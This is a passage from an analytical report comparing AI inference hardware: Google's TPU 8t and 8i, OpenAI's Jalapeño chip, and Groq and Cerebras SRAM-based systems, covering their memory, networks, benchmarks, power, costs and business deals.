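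| Chip | Users who fit | Time per decode step | Tokens per second, per user | Tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 92 | 26 ms | 38 | 3,500 |
| TPU 8t | 116 | 33 ms | 30 | 3,500 |
| TPU 8i | 188 | 33 ms | 30 | 5,600 |

By this estimate, an 8i produces 60 per cent more tokens than an 8t. The 8t does no better than Ironwood, the chip it replaces, because it has 12.5 per cent more memory but 11.5 per cent less memory bandwidth. According to an analysis by The Next Platform, cited by Tom's Hardware, Google used slower memory to improve manufacturing yield and lower the chip's cost. It could do so because a training chip rarely waits for its memory.

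The 8i's advantage per dollar is probably less than 60 per cent, because that chip should cost more to make than the 8t. According to heise online, the 8i has two compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and eight stacks of HBM, while the 8t has one compute die. ServeTheHome counts six stacks of HBM on the 8t. Google has not published a price for either chip.

The 8i has 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as the 8t. Vahdat writes that this keeps a model's active working set entirely on the chip, but 384 MB is small next to the caches of large models. It would hold the cache for one 5,000-token conversation with DeepSeek-V3, which has an unusually compact cache. The cache for a 64,000-token conversation with Llama 3.1 70B would fill the SRAM of 56 chips. When hundreds of people share a chip, most of their caches must stay in HBM, and the SRAM can hold only the parts in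 use at that moment.

Google also doubled the number of host processors in each 8i server. A host is an ordinary processor that prepares data and sends work to the accelerators. If it falls behind, the accelerators have to wait.

### Why a training network slows down answers

In a 3D torus, each chip links directly to six neighbours, two in each dimension, and the last chip in a row connects back to the first. Messages to more distant chips pass through the chips in between. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) trace this layout back to TPU v4 in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. TPU v2 and v3 used a 2D torus, with four neighbours per chip.

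A torus suits training because most of the traffic can move between neighbours. To add up gradients, for example, the chips in a row form a ring. Each chip sends part of its gradients to the next one, which adds its own numbers and passes on the result, until all the chips have the total. The messages are large and every link is busy, so the time this takes depends mainly on bandwidth. The pattern is also the same at every step, so engineers can schedule much of the exchange to happen while the chips are computing.

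A mixture-of-experts model produces less regular traffic, because a token may need experts on any chip in the group. In an 8 by 8 by 16 torus of 1,024 chips, a message has to go at most halfway round each ring, so the longest path is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The average path is about 8 hops, but a layer can't finish until its slowest result arrives. Messages are also small during decode, so extra bandwidth does little to speed them up.

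Boardfly shortens the paths between chips by adding direct links between distant parts of the network. Four chips on a tray form a ring. Eight trays, each connected to all the others by copper cables, make a group of 32 chips. Optical links connect each of the 36 groups directly to every other, and the longest path between chips is seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 50 per cent lower latency for communication-heavy work.

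The benefit to a user depends on how fast the model generates text. Suppose a hop takes half a microsecond and the model has 58 layers with experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Each output token then requires 116 trips across the network, one to the experts and one back in every such layer. If every trip takes the longest path, they add up to 0.93 milliseconds on the torus and 0.41 on Boardfly. A user who receives 30 tokens a second waits 33 milliseconds for each, so Boardfly cuts the wait by less than 2 per cent. At 200 tokens a second, it cuts the wait by about 10 per cent.

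Hops are only one source of delay. Ibarra and colleagues report that in many cases the torus delivers small messages between experts faster than Nvidia's switched network, even though every message there takes only one hop.

Training would gain little from Boardfly, and the layout would be hard to extend. Boardfly links every pair of groups directly, so 36 groups require links for 630 pairs. A training system of 9,600 chips would contain 300 such groups and require links for 44,850 pairs. In a torus, each chip needs six links regardless of the system's size.

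The two chips also differ in their specialized units. Chips often have to combine their data, for instance by adding up partial results, in operations called collectives. The 8i's Collectives Acceleration Engine does this at the edge of the chip, next to the network links, so according to ServeTheHome the data doesn't have to travel to the compute dies or through HBM. Google says the engine reduces the on-chip delay of collectives by up to five times. It replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores, which the 8t keeps in a newer form. A SparseCore fetches scattered entries from very large tables, such as those in recommendation systems, and can also handle some of the communication between chips.

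The 8t also has features that serving hardly needs. A separate network, Virgo, connects up to 134,000 of the chips, and a direct path from storage delivers training data faster. If a chip fails during a training run, the system can drop it, bring in a spare and resume from a saved copy of the model. Google aims to keep training productive more than 97 per cent of the time.

### Claimed gains and outside measurements

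Google claims that the 8t does up to 2.7 times as much large-scale training per dollar as Ironwood. It claims that the 8i does up to 80 per cent more inference per dollar than Ironwood, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models that must respond quickly. It says both chips do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood.

Since the baseline is an older chip, these figures combine the effect of the split with a year or more of other improvements. Isolating the effect of the split would require comparing the new chips with a combined chip of the same generation, or testing the 8t and 8i on the same job, and Google's announcements include neither comparison.

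Much of the training gain may come from the 8t's 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. Google (2025) put Ironwood's 8-bit speed at 4.6 quadrillion operations a second. The 8t's 4-bit speed is 2.7 times as high, the same as the improvement Google claims per dollar. At 8 bits, the 8t would be only about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood. ServeTheHome notes that some training calculations don't work in 4 bits, so developers who need more precision may gain much less than Google claims.

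Measurements from outside Google exist only for Ironwood. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed the 8t and 8i as "coming soon" in mid-November 2026. Google had promised them by the end of that year, but the analyst firm NAND Research gives a date of late 2027.

Ibarra and colleagues tested Ironwood with Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, using software that Google's engineers had helped tune. At 8 bits and 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on the B300. At about 20 tokens a second, Ironwood produced 50 per cent more tokens per dollar than the B200. Nvidia's chips did better than Ironwood when they used 4-bit numbers. GB300 racks with separate prefill and decode also performed about 30 per cent better per dollar than Ironwood at mid-range response times, although the TPU software for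 outside customers did not yet have an optimised version of that technique.

Ironwood could therefore compete with Nvidia's GPUs on cost while handling both training and inference. If the 8i delivered the full 80 per cent more tokens per dollar, the cost of a million tokens would fall from Ironwood's $0.181 to about $0.10, but Google doesn't promise that much improvement for every model and speed.

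The 8i is specialised for inference but is not a fast chip by current standards. Nvidia's Rubin R200, a GPU for both training and inference, has the same 288 GB of memory but 22 terabytes a second of bandwidth, more than two and a half times the 8i's. Tom's Hardware attributes the gap partly to Google's use of an older, cheaper kind of HBM. The 8i would need a lower price, lower power use or a better network to beat Rubin on cost per token.

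### How far the 8i is an inference chip

Vahdat says both chips can run various workloads, and Gupta and Mugazambi write that both support everything from training to serving. Google recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning as well as inference. The split between training and inference is therefore a matter of degree, and the 8i fits only the looser sense of inference-only hardware.

On paper, a full group of 8i chips could train a substantial model. The group has 332 terabytes of HBM and, if heise online's figure is right, almost three times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3. But pretraining a much larger model on tens of thousands of chips would require linking many such groups, and Google built the 8t's larger torus and Virgo network for training at that scale.

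Google also uses its training silicon for inference. In November 2026 it announced two more systems, the TPU 8tx and the TPU 8i Max. The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t but, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, connects the chips with Boardfly and uses AMD host processors. It is mainly for confidential inference for governments and regulated companies. Data normally has to be decrypted before a model can process it, and according to Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, the 8tx decrypts it in a protected area of the hardware. Google also recommends the 8tx for small-scale training.

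The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package for work with very long texts. This doubles the arithmetic throughput, SRAM and memory bandwidth per package, and the amount of silicon per rack.

### The cost of two designs

Designing two chips instead of one adds a second development cost, and each design's cost is spread over fewer units. Suppose each design costs $500 million and a company needs a million chips in total. One design adds $500 to the cost of each chip, and two add $1,000. If a chip otherwise costs $10,000, having separate designs must save about 5 per cent per chip to cover the extra cost. A company that needs only 50,000 chips would have to recover an extra $10,000 on each one, so separate designs make sense mainly for very large buyers. Google is one, and it also supplies TPUs to other companies. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Meta may rent 500,000 to 800,000 of them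 by 2027.

Google has reduced the cost by adding a second design partner. Broadcom, which worked on earlier TPUs, is responsible for the 8t, while MediaTek is reportedly handling the 8i. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimates that using both could make each chip up to 30 per cent cheaper than relying on Broadcom alone. That saving comes from competition between suppliers, so Google could have sought it with a single design too.

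Having two chips also adds software engineering work. Google says existing programs will run on the new generation, but the fastest code depends on the details of each chip. In *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon*, the analyst firm Futurum questions whether the returns will justify the extra engineering and warns that the added complexity could make TPUs harder to use for customers who don't work closely with Google. NAND Research calls the split the most aggressive bet on specialisation in the market and contrasts it with Amazon's Trainium3, a single design for training and inference.

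The cost of buying the wrong mix of training and inference chips is the hardest to estimate. Manufacturers need orders long before the chips are used, and nobody placing those orders can know how much training and serving customers will want by then. Tom's Hardware reports that MediaTek initially booked 20,000 wafers' worth of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and that the figure could rise to 150,000 by 2027.

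Suppose a company buys 500 of each chip at the same price, then finds that it needs the serving capacity of 700 8i chips. In the decode example, an 8t produced 62 per cent as many tokens as an 8i, so the company would need 320 of its 8t chips to make up the difference. That would leave 180 for training, compared with 300 if it had bought 700 8i chips and 300 8t chips at the start.

Buying too few 8t chips is a less serious mistake than buying too many, because surplus 8i chips are easier to put to use than surplus 8t chips. If the company needs as much training as 700 of the 8t would provide, it can replace the missing 200 with 250 of its 8i chips, since each has 80 per cent of the 8t's 4-bit speed. That leaves 250 for serving, instead of the 300 it would have had with the right split. This works as long as the extra training consists of experiments, reinforcement learning or smaller models.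 The 8i chips would be much less useful in one very large pretraining run.

DeepSeek avoids this risk by using one type of GPU for both training and inference. A company with both TPUs would lose some efficiency whenever it used the 8t for inference or the 8i for training.

Google's modular approach to design reduces the forecasting risk. Tom's Hardware reports that it can deliver specialised systems "in a matter of months rather than years". With the 8tx, for example, Google can put the 8t's silicon into inference systems if demand for training falls short. Google can also rent out capacity on either chip that its own teams don't need. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers. Ironwood also remains on sale for customers who want one chip for both training and inference. But modular design helps most before the chips are installed. Once an 8t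 is in a training cluster, turning it into an 8tx would mean replacing its host processors and rewiring its network.

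## OpenAI's inference-only chip, Jalapeño

Unlike Google's TPU 8i, which keeps some ability to train, Jalapeño, the first chip from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, is for inference only. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June 2026 as a new design for running language models, rather than an adapted general-purpose accelerator. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that the company is keeping the chip for its own use for now.

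OpenAI did the core design of Jalapeño. Broadcom, which also works on Google's TPU 8t, turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking. The electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

OpenAI says it took nine months to go from initial design to the November 2025 tape-out, when the finished design went to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months to the same tape-out because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. The nine months start with the first RTL, the code that describes a chip's circuits, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk. By then the engineers had a concept for the architecture, which OpenAI dated to late 2024 in the talk.

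Neither count includes testing and production. In June, OpenAI planned to start using the chip to answer customers' queries later in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). By August, the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

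In early December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that OpenAI might install about 300 megawatts of the chips at a data centre leased from SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The data centre still needs financing. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) adds that large shipments will not begin until late 2027, more than three years after the project started. According to Shan and colleagues, 128 chips, with their host computers and switches, draw about 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 300 megawatts would run up to 240,000 chips.

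### Short paths between memory and cores

A chip can have plenty of memory bandwidth and still spend much of its time waiting for data. In a GPU, data from HBM passes through several levels of a memory system that all the cores share, which adds delay. The GPU hides this delay by doing other work, but it has enough other work only when the batch is large.

Jalapeño divides its cores and HBM into slices and gives each slice of cores a short path to its own slice of memory. OpenAI's software places each part of the weights and the KV cache so that the cores mostly read from nearby memory. Cores combine partial results over an on-chip network built for that purpose, and a second, more flexible network carries the remaining traffic.

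The multiplication units also reduce data movement. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an outside analysis that draws on OpenAI's patents, describes a grid of multipliers that holds the weights in place while the numbers for each token flow through it. TPUs work similarly, but Jalapeño can handle smaller matrices efficiently, so it wastes less capacity on small batches or on models whose dimensions don't fit a large grid.

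The design makes the chip harder to program. Most accelerators rely on software to copy data into a core's local memory at set times. Jalapeño's cores instead have a cache and try to fetch data before they need it. This avoids some fixed delays but makes timing less predictable. OpenAI uses Codex, its coding agent, to search for code that works well. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. Each new family of models still needs its own code.

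Jalapeño has 216 GiB (232 GB) of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, with a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes a second, nearly twice that of a B200 or a TPU 8i. Its peak speed is 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. With 4-bit weights, it must process about 220 tokens each time it reads the weights to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 290 for the 8i. In the earlier example of a 100 GB model with 1 GB of cache per user, a Jalapeño would serve 131 users and produce about 8,700 tokens a second, while an 8i would produce 5,600.

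### The same chips for prefill and decode

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate machines, but OpenAI runs both on the same Jalapeños, so the KV cache can stay where prefill created it. Each phase leaves some parts of the chip mostly idle, and the chip switches them off to save power.

OpenAI's main reason is that the mix of work keeps changing. Suppose a company dedicates 40 chips to prefill and 60 to decode, and users start sending longer prompts, so that both phases need the same number of chips. The 40 prefill chips now limit the service, and 20 of the decode chips sit idle. If all 100 chips could do either job, none would have to sit idle. An operator can reassign chips between the two groups only if both groups use identical chips, as DeepSeek's do.

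This choice surprised Shan and colleagues, because Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs benefit considerably from separating the phases. They think separation can still be worthwhile where demand is large, stable and predictable. OpenAI's demand is large, but the mix of requests has changed a lot as people have moved from short questions to reasoning models and then to agents. A chip that takes three years to reach volume production has to handle such changes.

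### What the chip can do without

Leaving out training saves power most visibly. Jalapeño has one compute die, about the same size as each of the two in Nvidia's Rubin GPU and made with the same TSMC process. Each Rubin die performs 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, about 30 per cent more than Jalapeño, but uses 900 to 1,150 watts, while the whole Jalapeño package is rated at 700 watts. Shan and colleagues explain that an inference chip has less need to use more power for extra arithmetic speed, which would often go unused in decode.

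OpenAI could also manage with a smaller network. Each chip has 600 gigabytes a second of bandwidth to the other 127 chips in its rack and 200 gigabytes a second to a wider group of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of that size, but OpenAI has not described a network comparable to Google's Virgo for larger training runs.

Although Jalapeño is built only for inference, Tom's Hardware notes that its compute die is considerably larger than those of other inference accelerators and closer in size to those of training chips. OpenAI still relies on Nvidia because it needs other chips to train its models. TechInsights expects Jalapeño to cut inference costs and strengthen OpenAI's position in negotiations with Nvidia and other suppliers.

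### The August 2026 results

OpenAI published its measurements in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It ran three open models on the InferenceX benchmark, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The models were DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI compared the results with those of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, using the GB200 for GPT-OSS and the GB300 for the other two.

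Throughput in the table is the total number of input and output tokens divided by the chips' rated power. Each cell gives Jalapeño's result first and Nvidia's second.

| Model | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | End-to-end latency | Fastest speed per user, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 and 44,960 (1.9 times) | 1.03 s and 1.80 s | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 and 11,781 (1.7 times) | 1.65 s and 5.99 s | 700 and 169 |
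| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 and 11,862 (1.5 times) | 1.56 s and 5.31 s | 694 and 182 |

Jalapeño's end-to-end latency, the time from sending the prompt to receiving the last token, is 1.7 to 3.6 times lower than the GB300's. If an agent made fifty such requests to DeepSeek R1 in a row, they would take about five minutes on the GB300 and less than a minute and a half on Jalapeño.

These latencies fit the speeds in the last column, which a system reaches with very few users, and do not apply at peak throughput. At 700 tokens a second, for example, a 1,000-token answer takes 1.43 seconds, which is most of the 1.65 seconds in the table.

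OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño has 104 times the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek R1 when both give each user 169 tokens a second. This is the GB300's maximum speed, at which its throughput of 118 tokens a second per kilowatt corresponds to roughly one user on eight GPUs. Few providers would run it that way, so the ratio is less useful than the finding that Jalapeño keeps 62 per cent of its own peak throughput at this speed. Providers can therefore give users fast answers and keep most of the benefit of batching.

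The speeds for a single user support OpenAI's argument about delays inside the chip. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits. Reading them 700 times a second takes about 13 terabytes a second. That is less than the bandwidth of one Jalapeño, and the full model needs at least two chips to hold its weights. Even the fastest result therefore left much of the bandwidth unused, and delays must have taken up a large part of the time.

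### How fair the comparison is

OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Analysts from SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models scored as well on a set of maths problems as they do on Nvidia's chips. A fast but inaccurate version of a model would probably have failed that check. But SemiAnalysis did not run its full set of benchmarks.

The results in the table do not include speculative decoding, a technique providers commonly use, on either company's chips. According to ServeTheHome, when OpenAI compared Jalapeño without speculative decoding to a GB300 with it, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 shrank from 1.7 to 1.5 times in peak throughput per kilowatt and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in latency. This comparison favours Nvidia because OpenAI had not yet added the technique to its own chip.

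Dividing by rated power is also a problem, because a chip may draw less than its rating. The ratings are 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño's sustained draw never exceeded 550 watts in these tests, and dividing by measured power instead would improve its figures by at least 27 per cent. However, OpenAI gives no matching measurement for Nvidia's chips.

The ratings also leave out the host computers, switches and other equipment. With its share of these, a Jalapeño draws about 1.25 kilowatts, nearly 1.8 times its rating. If a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs draws 140 kilowatts, each GPU accounts for 1.94 kilowatts, about 1.4 times its rating. Counting this equipment reduces Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 from 1.7 times to about 1.3 times. Shan and colleagues, who divided throughput by the total power a facility draws, still found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell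 at almost every speed.

There are no results for Jalapeño on AgentX, the InferenceX test that imitates coding agents. AgentX would be more relevant than OpenAI's single-request test, since OpenAI designed the chip with agents in mind. Single requests are much easier to tune for than long sessions that keep reusing cached text. OpenAI's test also left out DeepSeek's V4 Pro and other recent models.

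Shan and colleagues also think Jalapeño should be compared with Rubin rather than Blackwell. Like Jalapeño, Rubin uses HBM4, and Nvidia had begun shipping it to customers in August 2026, long before Jalapeño's volume production. They report that Rubin produces 5.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. Even without speculative decoding, Jalapeño beat the best public Rubin results that used it, but the software for both chips was immature. OpenAI more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some speeds in under two weeks, and a revised version already in production should improve performance per watt by about 25 per cent. Nvidia can also expect gains before OpenAI has many chips installed.

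### Tokens from a fixed supply of power

OpenAI argues that performance per unit of power is a more useful measure than performance per chip. Shan and colleagues explain that power in data centres limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. Buying more chips takes less time than expanding a site's grid connection, cooling and backup generators. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says his company could ship significantly more chips but worries about whether customers could install them in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

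Measuring throughput per kilowatt rather than per chip also favors Jalapeño. Multiplying throughput per kilowatt by rated power gives about 13,700 tokens a second per chip on DeepSeek R1, compared with 16,500 for the GB300. Jalapeño also has lower throughput per chip on Kimi K2.5 and leads only on GPT-OSS, where it is compared with the older GB200.

For a company short of power, though, the gain per watt is valuable because an inference-only chip can free power for training. A data centre that has 100 megawatts for its chips and runs DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second with GB300s and almost 2 billion with Jalapeños. If demand stays the same, the Jalapeños need only 60 megawatts, and the company can use the other 40 for GPUs that train its next model. With the lower estimate of a 1.3-fold gain, it would free about 23 megawatts.

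### Why the cost per token falls less

A 1.7-fold gain per watt would cut the cost per token by 40 per cent only if every cost rose and fell with power. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs $2.31 an hour to own and run. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the chip and its share of the rack costs about $0.16 an hour, or 7 per cent of that total. Most of the rest pays for the hardware, and a data centre full of Jalapeños needs more chips than one full of GB300s.

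By rated power, two Jalapeños replace one GB300, and together they produce 1.7 times as many tokens. The cost per token falls by 40 per cent only if the two cost the same as one GB300, counting racks, electricity and space. If each costs 70 per cent as much as a GB300, the saving shrinks to 16 per cent. Above 83 per cent, tokens cost more on Jalapeño than on the GB300. OpenAI has not published the chip's cost. The company avoids Nvidia's high profit margin but pays a lower one to Broadcom, and it has to recover the cost of designing the chip.

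SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño and Rubin produced almost the same number of output tokens per dollar, although Jalapeño produced more per megawatt. Rubin was using speculative decoding and Jalapeño was not. Shan and colleagues say the technique makes tokens three to five times cheaper, so they expect Jalapeño to overtake Rubin once OpenAI adds it. The saving is probably much smaller at peak throughput, where large batches already keep the arithmetic units busy. Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times when the GB300 used speculative decoding, which implies that the technique raised the GB300's peak throughput by only about 10 per cent.

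If the cost per token is the same, Rubin has the advantage that its owner can also use it for training. With demand like DeepSeek's, that flexibility is worth about 18 per cent of the hourly cost. OpenAI could still do better with Jalapeño if it cannot get more electricity and has customers for the extra tokens.

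## The Groq and Cerebras chips, which keep models in on-chip memory

Jalapeño shortens the path from HBM to the cores, but the cores still wait for HBM. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip start-ups, avoid that wait by keeping a model's weights in SRAM, the memory on the chip itself. Their chips can generate a response for a single user much faster than GPUs usually do. But SRAM holds so little data that one copy of a large model needs many Groq chips, or several Cerebras chips, which are each the size of a dinner plate.

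### Weights in SRAM

SRAM sits beside the arithmetic units, in many small blocks that can all deliver data at once. According to Nvidia, which now sells Groq's technology, each Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit) has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, about seven times that of a Rubin GPU's HBM. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack combines 256 LPUs, which gives it 128 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of about 38,000 terabytes a second.

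Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole wafer, the silicon disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips. Its current model, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* compares it with Nvidia's H100, which has almost twice the memory but about a six-thousandth of the bandwidth.

An LPX rack could read the 100 GB model from the earlier example in about 2.6 microseconds instead of 12.5 milliseconds. If memory were the only limit, one user could receive hundreds of thousands of tokens a second.

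Actual speeds are far lower because of other delays. In August 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested an LPX rack with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. Nvidia reports a median of 3,431 tokens a second with prompts of 100,000 tokens, or 291 microseconds per token. Reading the weights takes less than 2 of those microseconds, even at 16 bits per number. Combining partial results from different chips probably takes much of the rest.

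Groq reduces this delay by scheduling every calculation and transfer before the model runs. In an ordinary network, chips have to choose a link, check that the receiver is ready and resolve conflicts before each transfer. For very small messages, this can take longer than sending the data. Groq's compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chips, can set the exact clock cycle of each step because the duration of each operation is known in advance. A chip can start sending a result once 320 bytes of it are ready, while still computing the rest.

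Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) explains that the company spreads a model's layers over several wafers and passes tokens from one wafer to the next. Most communication therefore stays within a wafer. However, a token occupies only one wafer at a time, so the system must process several tokens at once to keep all the wafers busy.

### How many devices one model needs

SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than HBM, which limits how much memory fits on a chip. The number of devices a model needs is the size of its weights divided by the memory on one device. DeepSeek R1 has 671 GB of 8-bit weights and each LPU holds 0.5 GB, so the model needs 1,342 LPUs, or six LPX racks.

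The table gives the minimum for the weights alone. The figure for Groq's first chip comes from More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*.

| Device | Memory | Devices for 8-bit weights | Devices for 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq's first chip | 230 MB | 2,918 | 1,459 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 500 MB | 1,342 (six racks) | 671 (three racks) |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 16 | 8 |
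| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 9 | 5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 3 | 2 |

The KV cache also needs space. The median AgentX request, with 142,000 input tokens, needs about 10 GB even in R1's compact cache. After storing R1's weights at 8 bits, six LPX racks would have 97 GB left, enough for nine such requests, and sixteen wafers would have room for three. One rack of 72 Rubin GPUs could hold about 2,000 of them.

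The investment firm Activant Capital argues in *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026) that Cerebras therefore cannot serve the most capable models to many users at once. Cerebras says its approach scales smoothly with model size. Cerebras now runs GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's largest models, but neither company has said how many wafers that takes or how many users share them.

### Speed for one user and output for all

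GPUs need large batches to produce tokens cheaply, which slows each user's answer. In principle, SRAM chips can avoid this trade-off. *Nvidia Inference* (2026), a technical article, gives an LPU's speed as 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, processing four tokens each time it reads the weights would keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 280 for the chip in the earlier example.

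In practice, the other delays leave most of the arithmetic units idle. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that one LPX rack can decode 11,000 tokens a second when running Gemma 4 31B. If that is its total output, the rack serves about three users at the measured speed and uses roughly 0.2 per cent of its peak arithmetic.

Going by OpenAI's tests, 72 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs would produce about 132,000 output tokens a second with DeepSeek R1. That is twelve times as much as the LPX rack, even though R1 uses slightly more parameters per token than Gemma and the GPUs would also be processing the prompts. However, each user would get a much slower answer.

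The next table shows speeds for a single user. The Claude figures come from *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026). The ordinary speed of GPT-5.6 Sol is calculated from OpenAI's statement that the Cerebras version is up to 14 times as fast.

| System or service | Model | Tokens per second, per user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard service | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54 |
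| Anthropic's standard service | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 |
| Anthropic's fast mode | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 170 |
| GB300, fastest setting in OpenAI's tests | DeepSeek R1 | 169 |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 |

The models differ greatly in size, so readers cannot use the table to rank the chips. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* also points out a flaw in Nvidia's claim that LPX is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. Nvidia's result came from a private system before release, while its competitors' came from live public services.

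The gap can be much smaller when the chips run the same model. TensorFeed cites an older comparison in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 2,522 tokens a second on Cerebras and 1,038 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Operators normally run GPUs well below their top speed because larger batches are cheaper, so a comparison with a standard GPU service partly reflects that choice. Chips with HBM are also catching up. Jalapeño, for example, reached 700 tokens a second on DeepSeek R1.

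### The two deals

Nvidia made its $20 billion deal with Groq on 24 December 2025. Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA’s LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure* describes it as a non-exclusive licence and a transfer of key staff. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, became Nvidia's chief software architect, according to *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社. Groq still runs its own inference service and plans to install LPX racks for it.

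Nvidia announced the LPX rack in March 2026. According to a summary on daily.dev, it replaced Rubin CPX, a chip Nvidia had planned for prefill. In August Nvidia said the rack was in full production and named Nebius as the first cloud company to adopt it. Nebius planned to have its racks running by the end of 2026. Samsung makes the LPUs, and they need no HBM, so they do not compete with Nvidia's GPUs for TSMC's production capacity or for scarce memory.

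In January 2026, OpenAI signed a contract for Cerebras to build and host 750 megawatts of computing capacity in stages through 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the value at more than $10 billion. Gardizy and Pau of The Information later reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay more than $20 billion over three years. OpenAI would also provide about $1 billion for data centres and receive warrants, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares.

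Cerebras has delivered little of this capacity so far. At the end of September 2026 it had $26 billion of outstanding orders, much of it from OpenAI (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026). Its revenue for the quarter was $211 million, and at that rate it would need about 31 years to fulfil those orders. Most of the revenue came from cloud services, which grew by 265 per cent in a year while hardware sales fell (24/7 Wall St., *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026*, 2026). Amazon's cloud division AWS, Oracle and Microsoft have also signed deals, but the backlog grew by only $1 billion between August and the end of September. Cerebras expects revenue from Microsoft to begin in early 2027.

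The first product of the OpenAI contract was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) gives its speed as more than 1,000 tokens a second. OpenAI first offered it to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and a few business partners. Part of the speed came from the smaller model, which was also less capable. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports that Codex-Spark scored 58.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 77.3 per cent for the full GPT-5.3-Codex.

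In August 2026 OpenAI began offering the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, in a service called Ultrafast. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a limited preview for selected customers, with wider access as capacity grows. Cerebras also introduced the CS-4, a system built around the same WSE-3. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that the CS-4 doubles the speed each user gets by running the wafer at a higher clock rate and power, at about the same cost as the previous system.

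### Systems that combine GPUs with another chip

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs of the same type. Other systems run prefill on GPUs and decode on a different type of chip.

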